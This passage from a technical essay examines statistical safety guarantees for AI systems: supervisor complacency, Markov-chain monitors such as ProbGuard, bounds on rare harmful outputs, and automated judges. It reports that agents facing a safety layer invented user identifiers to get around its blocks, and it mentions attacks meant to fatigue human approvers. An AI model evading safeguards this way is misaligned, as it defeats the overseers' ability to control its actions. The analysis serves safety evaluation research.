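Adaptation is especially a problem for a safety model when people respond to the system's own reliability. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking a tool's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing well. Suppose a machine makes an error in 2% of tasks and its supervisor catches 60% of the errors, so harm follows in 0.8% of tasks. If an upgrade halves the error rate to 1%, an analyst who keeps the old catch rate will predict harm in 0.4% of tasks. But if the supervisor comes to trust the better machine and catches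 only 20% of its errors, the rate of harm is still 0.8%.

### How much a small shift can add

The total variation distance gives a simple limit on the damage. For two distributions over complete runs, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Harm is an event, so if behaviour after deployment differs from behaviour in the study by a distance of at most η per run,

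failure probability after deployment ≤ failure probability in the study + η

The increase can be as large as η. For example, if a supervisor starts switching off the alarm in one shift in 100 (η = 0.01), and harm follows every time, a system with a proven failure probability of 0.1% could then have one of about 1.1%. The unmeasured change of 1% is ten times the 0.1% target, and more data from the original study cannot reduce it. Such a change is also easy to miss. If it affects one run in 100, there is a 13% chance that it does not occur in the first 200 runs.

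This is the worst case. Total variation counts all changes in behaviour equally, although most do not lead directly to harm. The Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far the behaviour moves, can be less pessimistic. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) adds a term to its guarantee that depends on the ratio of the size of the shift to a built-in safety margin. For example, if supervisors' response times change by 0.05 seconds on average, at most 5% of them can change by a second or more. A system designed with one second to spare would therefore fail in at most an additional 5% of cases.

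*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) builds the allowance into the choice of controller by looking for one that works for every distribution within a set Wasserstein distance of a nominal one. Both methods assume that the change is no larger than a stated amount, which is a weaker assumption than no change at all. Data collected before deployment can't show how people will behave afterwards, so the amount has to be based on other evidence. Earlier deployments of similar systems are probably the best guide.

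### Monitoring the assumptions

Defenders of these methods can reply that every safety argument depends on assumptions about people, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. An expert who judges a system safe may also assume, without writing it down, that supervisors stay alert. When the assumption is a number, such as a miss rate of at most 3%, the operator can check it during use and recalculate the bound if the observed rate is higher.

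This is a good answer for frequent events with quick feedback. Suppose the miss rate doubles from 3% to 6%, and the operator starts Wald's sequential test of 3% against 6% on the same day, with a 5% chance of each type of error. On average, the test detects the change after about 220 alarms. A supervisor who answers ten alarms per shift reaches that number in about a month of working days, and 100 supervisors whose miss rates double together reach it in less than a day.

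Monitoring for changes in the failure rate works less well when harm is rare. Detecting an increase in failure probability from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 7,000 runs on average, and around 14 of them will have ended in harm. A widely used system reaches 7,000 runs sooner, but with about as many harmful runs. The operator must also find out about the harm, which may take minutes for a missed alarm in a control room but years for a silent defect in software.

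Operators can get earlier warning by planting harmless tests among the real events, as Anthropic's experimenters did with the dangerous command. One planted alarm per shift for each of 100 supervisors would give 100 observations a day of something that might otherwise happen once a year. This seems the best available way to get data on rare events, although people may learn to recognise the tests or become more alert because they expect them.

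A re-estimated bound describes the period in which the operator collected the data. Applying it to the next month still assumes that behaviour stays the same, however much the operator monitors. If behaviour changes in a pattern, such as a decline over each session, the analyst can model the change by adding the number of earlier requests to the state. A sudden change is harder to model, especially if someone causes it on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work that anticipates attacks designed to tire people into approving whatever they see. To guard against such a change, the operator would need either an assumed limit on how fast behaviour can shift or a safeguard that works even if the supervisor approves everything.

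## How data requirements grow with the state space

Adding a hidden variable such as fatigue to the model multiplies the number of states. Ten yes-or-no features of a supervisor's situation give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Larger models need more data because each state needs its own observations and because the allowed error probability δ has to cover more confidence intervals. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also produce larger errors in the failure probability.

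### More intervals and more states

Splitting δ is cheap. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 observations of a single probability. With δ split over a million transitions, the requirement becomes

ln(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 87,500

This is less than five times as many.

However, the 87,500 observations are all for a single state–action pair. If each pair has ten possible next states, a million transitions correspond to 100,000 pairs, which require at least 8.75 billion observations. A supervisor who answers ten alarms per shift would have to work 875 million shifts to provide them.

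Even that assumes the visits are spread evenly. If one state occurs in only one alarm in 10,000, the analyst has to wait for 875 million alarms to see it often enough. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) shows that the number of samples needed to learn a chain from one long recording necessarily depends on how often the rarest state occurs and on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the influence of the chain's starting state fades.

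Some questions can be answered without visiting every state. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) compares estimating one probability, that the system fails before it returns to its starting state, with learning a chain that is accurate for every property expressible in computation tree logic (CTL). CTL is a formal language for statements about what a system can or must eventually do. The table gives the average number of observed steps needed for an error of at most ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

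| Model | States | Steps for one failure probability | Steps for all CTL properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state leads to every other | 30 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| Every state leads to every other | 200 | 18,335 | 79,823 |
| Nine components that fail and get repaired | 64 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |

The third model has fewer states than the second but needs over 20 times as much data for the full logic. The state in which all nine components have failed hardly ever occurs. An analyst can establish that this state is rare without ever seeing it, but must see it many times to predict what happens afterwards.

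About 38,000 runs were enough to estimate a single failure probability to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence, even in a model of a contract-signing protocol that has 616 billion states. Bazille and colleagues prove that the failure probability in the learned chain equals the share of recorded runs that failed; both are 3% in the supervisor model, for example. Learning a chain is therefore no better than counting failures for estimating this probability. A chain is useful for other questions, such as how dangerous the present state is, which do need data from each state.

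### How small errors become large ones

For example, suppose that in each minute the supervisor is away from the desk, there is a 0.1% chance of an unanswered critical alarm, as before, and a 0.1% chance that the supervisor comes back first. Half of all absences then end in a missed alarm. An analyst who estimates these chances as 0.05% and 0.15% will conclude that only a quarter of absences do. An error of 0.05 percentage points in each estimated chance produces an error of 25 percentage points in the result, 500 times as large.

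The error grows because the wrong probabilities apply in every minute of an absence, and an absence lasts 500 minutes on average. This matches the earlier limit of T × η/2 on the error over T steps, with the average duration in place of T.

Bazille and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity called conditioning. For each state from which failure is possible but not certain, they find the chance that the outcome is settled within a given number of steps. Dividing the number of steps by the lowest of these chances gives an amplification factor, B. In the example, the lowest chance is 0.2% in one step, so B is 500. For a guarantee that covers all properties, B is the largest value over all possible targets.

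To keep the final error below ε, the analyst needs local errors below about ε/B. Errors shrink only with the square root of the number of observations, so the requirement grows with the square of B. The rule for the number of visits n to each state is

n ≥ (1.1 × B)² × H

where H is the number of visits that would be enough without amplification, and the factor 1.1 leaves room for an adjustment to unseen transitions. The analyst has to know which transitions are possible. The proof also controls the error of each transition separately where it needs the total over all next states, so the requirement may be too low for states with many successors.

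In other cases the rule requires far more data than necessary. For the absent supervisor, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 14 million observed minutes, or 27 years. Much of the amplification comes from recording every minute in which nothing happens. If an analyst instead treats each absence as one trial with two outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 absences, which take about 64 days to observe.

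### Replacing text with predicates

The state of a language model includes all the text it is working from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of only 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Using the whole text as the state would satisfy the Markov property, because the text contains everything the model bases its next step on. But the text gets longer with every step, so a run would never return to an earlier state. Few states would occur in more than one run, so there would be almost no repeated transitions to count.

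Abstraction replaces the text with a few predicates, which are true-or-false statements. For a household robot, these might be "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ states, and each can occur often enough to yield an estimate. But one abstract state now covers very different situations, which is the same problem as hidden fatigue.

Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. In half of these cases, somebody has just asked the robot to fetch a parcel, and it leaves with 90% probability. In the other half, it leaves with 2% probability. The learned chain gives a probability of 46% for both, however much data the analyst collects. An interval covering both cases would have to run from 2% to 90%, but the analyst can't find those limits from counts that mix the two.

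### Smoothness in physical systems

Engineers have the same problem with physical systems, since a car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, but for these systems they can often bound the error. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings et al., 2025) divides the space of positions and speeds into regions and makes each region a state of an interval MDP. Each interval runs from the lowest to the highest probability of reaching the next region, over all the points in the area that the action aims for.

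A limited number of test points can cover a whole region because the motion is smooth. If two cars that start 10 cm apart can be at most 12 cm apart one step later, a result for one also holds for the other with a margin of 12 cm.

The method also does not need separate data for each state, because the random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, has the same distribution everywhere. One set of 10,000 recorded disturbances can be used for every transition. Adding states does make the estimates slightly less precise, because the allowed error probability is divided among more transitions. Nazeri and colleagues divide a total of 5% among 500,000 transitions. If none of the 10,000 disturbances leads to a particular region, the upper limit on the probability of that transition is 0.17%, compared with 0.04% if it were the only transition in the model.

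In a later paper, *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), Nazeri, Badings and colleagues no longer need to observe the disturbance separately. They need only noisy records of where the system was, what control it received and where it went, plus an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two starting points.

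Text has no obvious distance measure under which nearby texts lead to similar behaviour. "Delete the file" and "do not delete the file" differ by two words but call for opposite actions. The randomness in an agent's choices also varies between situations, so observations from one state can't replace observations from another. An abstraction of an agent can still be useful, but its error can't be bounded by assuming that nearby states produce similar behaviour or that the randomness is the same in every state.

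### ProbGuard

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a paper revised in 2026, apply abstraction to AI agents. ProbGuard is a monitor that tries to predict unsafe behaviour early enough to prevent it. It has four steps:

1. An expert describes the unsafe states and the relevant predicates. For a household agent, the unsafe state might be that the stove has been on for more than ten minutes while the agent was out of the kitchen. The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision.
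2. ProbGuard translates recorded runs into sequences of abstract states and counts the transitions. In the stove example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 observed steps from the state in which it was off, or 16.85%.
3. It turns the counts into a Markov chain and calculates the probability of staying safe from each state.
4. While the agent is working, it looks up this probability for the current state. If the probability is below a threshold θ, it halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

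Plain counting would give zero probability to every transition that did not occur. ProbGuard can avoid this with Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to each permitted transition. If the chain moved from state i to state j in nᵢⱼ of nᵢ visits, and state i has kᵢ permitted successors, the estimate is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

For the attentive supervisor, who had no misses in 160 alarms, smoothing gives an estimated miss rate of 1/162, or 0.6%. This keeps the estimate above zero but doesn't provide an upper confidence bound, which is 1.9% for the same record.

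In principle, ProbGuard keeps collecting runs until every state meets the rule of Bazille and colleagues. The learned chain's estimate would then be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, if the abstract states have the Markov property. In the experiments, Wang and Wei instead stopped at 30 runs per scenario or task.

#### Warnings before traffic violations

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system from Baidu that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Many traffic rules set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. ProbGuard tracks these deadlines by adding a countdown to the state, which multiplies the number of states by about a hundred. The extra states require no extra data, because the countdown is deterministic and adds no unknown probabilities.

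The table shows how many seconds before each violation the monitor gave its first warning. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

| Rule broken in the scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light (1) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Avoid a collision (1) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Stop at a red light (2) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
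| Stop at a red light (3) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid a collision (2) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms in safe driving** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where safe driving always set off the alarm too, so it has little practical value. At θ = 0.3, where the results are more meaningful, four of the seven warnings came at least six seconds ahead, but the other three came less than a second ahead, too late for a person to do much.

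The absence of false alarms at θ = 0.3 also needs a confidence interval, because Wang and Wei tested safe driving in six scenarios. If they ran each scenario once and the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate would be 39%.

The paper describes the predicted probabilities as well calibrated. In a left-turn test, the model predicted a 47% risk of collision for a slow car, and 57% when another vehicle had priority. Thirty runs are too few to distinguish these risks. If these were simple counts of 14 and 17 collisions in 30 runs, the 95% intervals would be 28–66% and 37–75%.

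#### Fewer unsafe household tasks

The household tests used an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in a simulated home. The last column assumes that no run counts as both unsafe and completed, which is consistent with the first row.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Warning in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |
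| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |

Adding a warning to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. Halting the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, mostly by stopping it from finishing tasks. For every 100 completed tasks, there were 68 unsafe runs without the monitor, 29 with warnings and 25 with halting. By this measure, halting is only slightly safer than warning, and the agent completes less than a quarter as many tasks as it does with warnings.

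### What certification would take

Wang and Wei acknowledge that 30 runs are well below what certification requires. They calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for an error of at most ten percentage points at 95% confidence. The amplification factor in these models was moderate, ranging from 1 to 481, because a household task moves forward, for example from picking up an object to putting it in a cupboard.

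For the driving models, the factor was between 10⁷ and 10⁸. Apollo records a state every tenth of a second, and the abstract state stays the same more than 99.9% of the time. Without amplification, a model with 16 states and a factor of 10⁷ would need about 80 visits to each state. The rule multiplies this by (1.1 × 10⁷)², which gives about 10¹⁶ visits. At ten visits per second, that is 31 million years of driving in each state, or 3 billion years with a factor of 10⁸.

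The example of the absent supervisor suggests that a better analysis could reduce these figures considerably. Wang and Wei instead use unsmoothed frequencies in the driving models. They cite the weaker theorem of Bazille and colleagues for a single failure probability, which requires only 185 to 1,016 runs. Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 runs for counting failures in whole runs.

This theorem does not certify the monitor, though, because it covers the probability of failure from the start of a run, whereas the monitor predicts from the car's current state. Some states may occur in only one or two runs. Plain frequencies also give zero probability to any dangerous transition absent from the runs.

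Neither theorem covers errors in the abstraction. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their predicates may omit something that affects future behaviour, and that the PAC guarantee would not account for this. The chain is also specific to one agent, so a developer who replaces the underlying language model needs new runs.

### Useful monitors and certified systems

A monitor can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. If it gives one state 30% when the true figure is 10%, and another 60% when the true figure is 40%, it still identifies the more dangerous state, and a suitable threshold will separate the two. The household results show that the warnings helped in those tests, but not that any particular probability was accurate.

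An analyst can also certify the monitored system without certifying the chain, by counting unsafe outcomes in complete runs with the monitor on. If 299 independent runs produce no unsafe outcome, the failure probability is below 1% with 95% confidence, however many states the agent has. The monitor is then there only to make the system safer, and the guarantee does not depend on its probabilities.

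The same reasoning applies to testing a learned model of a deterministic program. Such a model is often a Mealy machine, which has a finite number of states and produces an output for each input. The analyst feeds 299 independent random input sequences to both the program and the learned machine. If their outputs agree on every sequence, the analyst has a PAC guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the two disagree on fewer than 1% of sequences drawn in the same way.

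If the two disagree, the analyst corrects the machine and tests it on new sequences. To keep the overall confidence, each new round can use half of the previous round's share of δ, so each round needs about 69 more sequences than the last. But the guarantee doesn't cover unusual inputs, and an attacker could deliberately look for the remaining 1%.

### The evidence on probabilistic guarantees for agents

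Probabilistic methods are still rare in this field. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Only one, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model such as a Markov chain. The true share may be somewhat different, since a repeated search found 11 relevant papers the review had missed. Dantas and colleagues also mention AgentGuard, which is not among the 38 studies and learns an MDP of the agent while it runs.

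A review rated the certainty of nine main claims in the field on a four-level scale from medical research. Seven received the lowest rating, "Very Low", including the claim that probabilistic monitoring can warn of a violation up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, which rests on a single study. The review also found that verification methods have so far handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions, because the number of states to check grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

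In places Dantas and colleagues are too generous to ProbGuard. They write that PAC guarantees bound the accuracy of its warnings, but the tested models had too little data for those guarantees to apply. They give the task completion rate as 80.4%, but that is a percentage of the unmonitored agent's rate, and the actual rate was 47.7%. They also recommend probabilistic monitoring for high-stakes uses because 15.84 seconds gives a human supervisor time to act, but that was the longest of the seven warnings at the threshold that produced no false alarms.

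In another study from the review, a safety layer blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled customer transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented user identifiers to get around the blocks. Runs recorded before the safety layer was added would contain few examples of this behaviour. A chain, or any other model, learned from those runs could predict the original agent accurately and still be wrong about the same agent once a monitor starts to intervene.

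## Bounds on rare harms from language models

A developer can certify a language model in the same way as a monitored agent, by labelling its answers to a sample of queries as harmful or harmless and computing a Clopper–Pearson bound on the rate of harmful answers. This works however many texts are possible. But a model with very many users can do a lot of harm even when harmful answers are too rare for an ordinary test to detect.

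### Test sizes at deployment scale

By the 3/n rule, an analyst needs about three billion independent trials without a harmful answer to exclude a harm rate above one in a billion with 95% confidence. Reading those answers at one a minute would take a person 25,000 working years.

A harm rate of one in a billion is a reasonable target. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each sent ten queries a week, that rate would mean about 12 harmful answers a week. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A test of 1,000 queries that finds no harmful answers shows only that the harm rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 36 million harmful answers a week.

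More generally, after n trials with no harmful answers, the upper bound on the expected number of harmful answers in N later queries is about 3N/n. Showing that a deployment will produce at most one harmful answer on average thus takes about three times as many test queries as the deployment will handle. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that behaviour nobody saw during development will become prominent once a model is in use.

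Developers also search for harmful answers by optimising the query until the model gives one. This can reveal a fault much faster than random testing, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure does not give its probability. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice and can miss behaviour that will occur.

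### The model's randomness and the users' queries

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful answer another. This randomness is easy to study because a computer can repeat a query thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests and five small open models. They compared a single answer, made by always taking the most probable token, with 10,000 random ones.

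| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeating requests does not reduce the second source of uncertainty, which is what people ask. The experiment produced over three million answers per model but covered only 313 requests. This is the same problem as recording many decisions by a few people. Suppose that one real query in a million is of a kind that the model answers harmfully 10% of the time. The overall harm rate is then one in ten million. A random sample of 100,000 real queries has a 90% chance of containing no queries of this kind, in which case repeating the sampled queries would never reveal the problem.

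Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 0.15% with the most dangerous rewording. For another, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

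The analyst therefore needs a random sample of real queries. Before launch, the closest substitutes are queries from a beta test or from the logs of an earlier model, and both carry a risk of distribution shift. In a conversation, people's queries also depend on the model's previous answers. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user, but the analyst would then need evidence that the simulation behaves like real users.

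After launch, user queries serve as the sample. At 12 billion queries a week, three billion trials take less than two days, but someone still has to label the answers, and users will already have been exposed to any harm.

### Labels from an automated judge

Since people cannot read billions of answers, developers use an automated judge, often another language model, to label them. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers from two models under attack. By human labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on one model and 5.0% on the other, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and its figure was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes but 1.3% when only the top score did.

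A judge can also get the total roughly right even though most of the answers it flags are harmless. People found 48 harmful answers in the set. One judge missed 35 of these and flagged 45 others, so only 13 of its 58 flags were correct. Its rate of 5.6% was still not far from the human figure of 4.6%. On a different set of answers, the two kinds of error might not cancel out.

When harm is rare, false positives dominate. If the true harm rate is θ, the judge catches a share r of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the judge reports a rate of

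rθ + f(1 − θ)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that when the harm rate θ and the judge's false positive rate f are both 0.1%, about half of all flags are false. At a harm rate of one in a billion, the same judge would raise about a million false flags for every true one.

People can remove the false flags by rechecking every answer the judge flags. Among three billion answers, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces three million flags. Reading them at one a minute would take 25 working years, which is expensive but possible. Rechecking does not find harmful answers that the judge misses. Suppose the recheck confirms no harm, and the judge also flags all 50 harmful answers in a separate test. If the analyst splits a 5% error probability evenly between the two steps, the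 judge catches at least 93% of harmful answers, and the harm rate is at most 1.3 in a billion. This bound requires the 50 answers to be a random sample of the harmful answers that users would encounter, and no such sample exists for harms that have not yet happened.

The people who recheck the flags make mistakes too. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), human labellers answer "negative" more often when positives are rare, and so miss more of them. A reviewer who has just dismissed 1,000 false flags may therefore miss a real one, much like the supervisor who has just answered ten false alarms.

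Dobi and colleagues describe a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. To find enough violations, the system is more likely to sample content with more views or a higher risk score from another model. It divides each result by the probability of drawing that item, so that oversampling risky content does not inflate the estimate. A language model labels the sample, and before launch the team compared its labels with the majority vote of three people. Using the model for labelling reduced the cost by more than a factor of ten. An AI company could sample its users' queries in the same way, but the estimate's confidence intervals rest on a normal approximation, so they are unreliable when the sample contains few violations.

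### Prediction-powered inference

If people label a random part of the sample, the analyst can use their labels to correct the judge's. The leading method is prediction-powered inference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a version that amounts to

estimate = H + λ(J_all − J_checked)

Here H is the harm rate among the answers that people labelled, J_checked is the share of those answers that the judge flagged, and J_all is the share it flagged in a much larger set without human labels. The analyst chooses λ, the weight on the judge, to make the estimate as precise as possible.

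Suppose people label 1,000 answers and find 20 harmful. The judge flags 32 of the same answers, including 18 of the harmful ones, and flags 3.0% of another 100,000. The labelled answers look slightly more dangerous than average to the judge, so the method lowers the human figure a little. The best λ is about 0.56, which gives

2.0% + 0.56 × (3.0% − 3.2%) = 1.9%

With the judge, the 95% margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the human labels alone. People would have to label about 2,000 answers to get the same precision without the judge. This agrees with a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that a judge that explains half of the variation in the human labels halves the number of labels needed.

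The margin of error is only approximate, though, and can be too small. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), basic prediction-powered intervals with nominal 95% coverage contained the true value only about 87% of the time when few items had labels. Corrected versions stayed within about one percentage point of 95%. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) found that intervals contained the true value less often than intended in data on credit card fraud, where a random sample of the planned size would have included fewer than six frauds on average. The prediction model had also given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so a sample that concentrated on suspicious cases could easily miss them.

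The approximation fails completely when none of the labelled answers are harmful. If people and the judge agree that 1,000 answers are harmless, the judge's observed error is zero. With λ = 1, the method then reports the judge's own rate as if the judge never missed a harm. An exact bound shows only that the judge misses a harm in fewer than 0.3% of answers. To lower this bound to one in a billion with a random sample, people would again have to label three billion answers.

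*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit α. The test uses a small human-labelled set to estimate the share of failures that the judge flags (r) and the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake (f). A model passes if the judge's flag rate on a large set is below a threshold. This threshold is f + (r − f)α, the flag rate expected from a model exactly at the limit, lowered to allow for errors in the estimates of r and f.

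Feng and colleagues say their method guarantees control of false certification in finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term of unspecified size, which shrinks only with the square root of the numbers of labels. The error term matters little in their main simulation, which has 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. If the failure rate were 0.1%, however, 100 human labels would contain no failures about 90% of the time, in which case the analyst could not estimate r. They acknowledge that their approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead.

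Their formula also shows how accurate a judge must be to improve on human labels alone. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, the true failure rate is 0.05%, and the judge catches 90% of failures. The judge then helps only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.02%. In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, prediction-powered inference was usually better than their own test at certifying models whose true failure rate was below the limit.

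A developer who releases a new model every few months may want to reuse the human labels from the last one, but Fiedler shows that this can give misleading results. On biology questions, one judge was much better at recognising correct answers from one model than from another. Applying the same correction to both models ranked the less accurate one first, with high confidence. These were tests of accuracy, but a judge of harm could have the same problem if a new model's harmful answers are harder to recognise.

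### Lower bounds that need no sampling

The remaining methods try to learn about harms too rare to appear in a sample. They assume that the analyst, or a judge, can recognise a harmful answer. Their results differ in kind:

| Method | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Counting harmful answers in random trials | Upper and lower bounds | Guarantee at the stated confidence level |
| Searching the tree of possible answers | Lower bound | Guarantee without sampling error |
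| Importance sampling | Estimate | Correct on average, but possibly far too low in any one study |
| Extreme-value extrapolation | Forecast | Depends on the assumed shape of the tail |

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of answers a model could give to one fixed prompt. Each branch adds a token, and the model supplies that token's exact probability. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path.

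Harm is defined so that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. When the program reaches a harmful partial answer, it can count every continuation as harmful without exploring further. Suppose a model starts its answer with a certain token 0.1% of the time and then follows it with a second token 20% of the time, and the two tokens together are already harmful. The probability of harm is then at least 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02%. The program adds up the probabilities of all such branches. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the sum is a lower bound that needs no confidence level.

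The full tree is far too large to search, so the program has to find harmful branches quickly. Nazeri and colleagues take the difference between the model's average internal activations on 64 harmful answers and on 64 harmless ones, which gives a direction associated with harm. The program then expands partial answers that are probable and whose activations are close to this direction. If the direction predicts harm poorly, the program finds less harm and the bound is lower but still valid.

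The printed pseudocode never removes a finished branch from the list of candidates, so a program that follows it literally could count the same answer repeatedly. The argument is valid only if the actual program counts each branch once.

The researchers ran seven tests on three open models, with answers of up to 128 tokens. They gave the search and ordinary sampling the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. The table shows results from six of the tests. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely.

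| Model | Temperature | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 0–26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 | 0–4.9% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.4 | 0–10.0% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 0–8.6% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 2.4–20.7% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 2.7–23.5% | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first row, the true probability of harm could be between about two in 100 trillion and one in four. The upper limit is high because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 complete answers. A million harmless answers would lower the upper limit to about four in a million.

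The method works best in the second row. If the safety target for this prompt were one in a billion, the lower bound would prove that the model exceeds it by a factor of about 600. If the true probability were equal to the bound, ordinary sampling would need about five million answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was harmful.

The last two rows show the opposite. Sampling found several harmful answers because they were common enough, and its lower limit was millions of times higher than the tree's in one test and trillions of times in the other. When harm is spread over a huge number of wordings, each has a tiny probability, and a short search adds up only a few of them.

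None of these lower bounds can certify a model. In principle, the same tree also gives an upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of the complete answers found to be harmless. But the program has to complete an answer before counting it as harmless, whereas it can sometimes count a whole branch as harmful after a few tokens. If a model's most probable token has a 90% probability at every step, its most probable 128-token answer has a probability of only 0.9¹²⁸, or about one in 700,000. The program would have to complete an enormous number of harmless answers before the upper bound fell noticeably below 100%.

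The lower bound in the first row, 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, shows only that harm is possible and is compatible with a target of one in a billion. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model cannot be certified as safe, which is too strong for that row. In most of the tests, an answer also counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list, so the bounds apply to those terms, which can appear in harmless text too. Each bound holds for one prompt and one set of sampling options, and the researchers leave distributions of prompts to future work.

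### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm itself. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harm is common, and then correct for the difference between the versions. This method is called importance sampling. Each harmful answer x counts as

P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x)

instead of 1, and each harmless answer counts as 0. The average over all the samples is the estimate.

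Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the unsafe version 50% of the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000 of an answer, so the estimate of the original model's rate is (250/5,000)/500, or 0.01%. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

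Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They compute this vector from the average difference between safe and unsafe examples. They blend the resulting token probabilities with those of the original model, and can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They use 10% of the requests to search over these settings for the version expected to give the most precise estimates. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across their experiments, which also covered flattery and made-up facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

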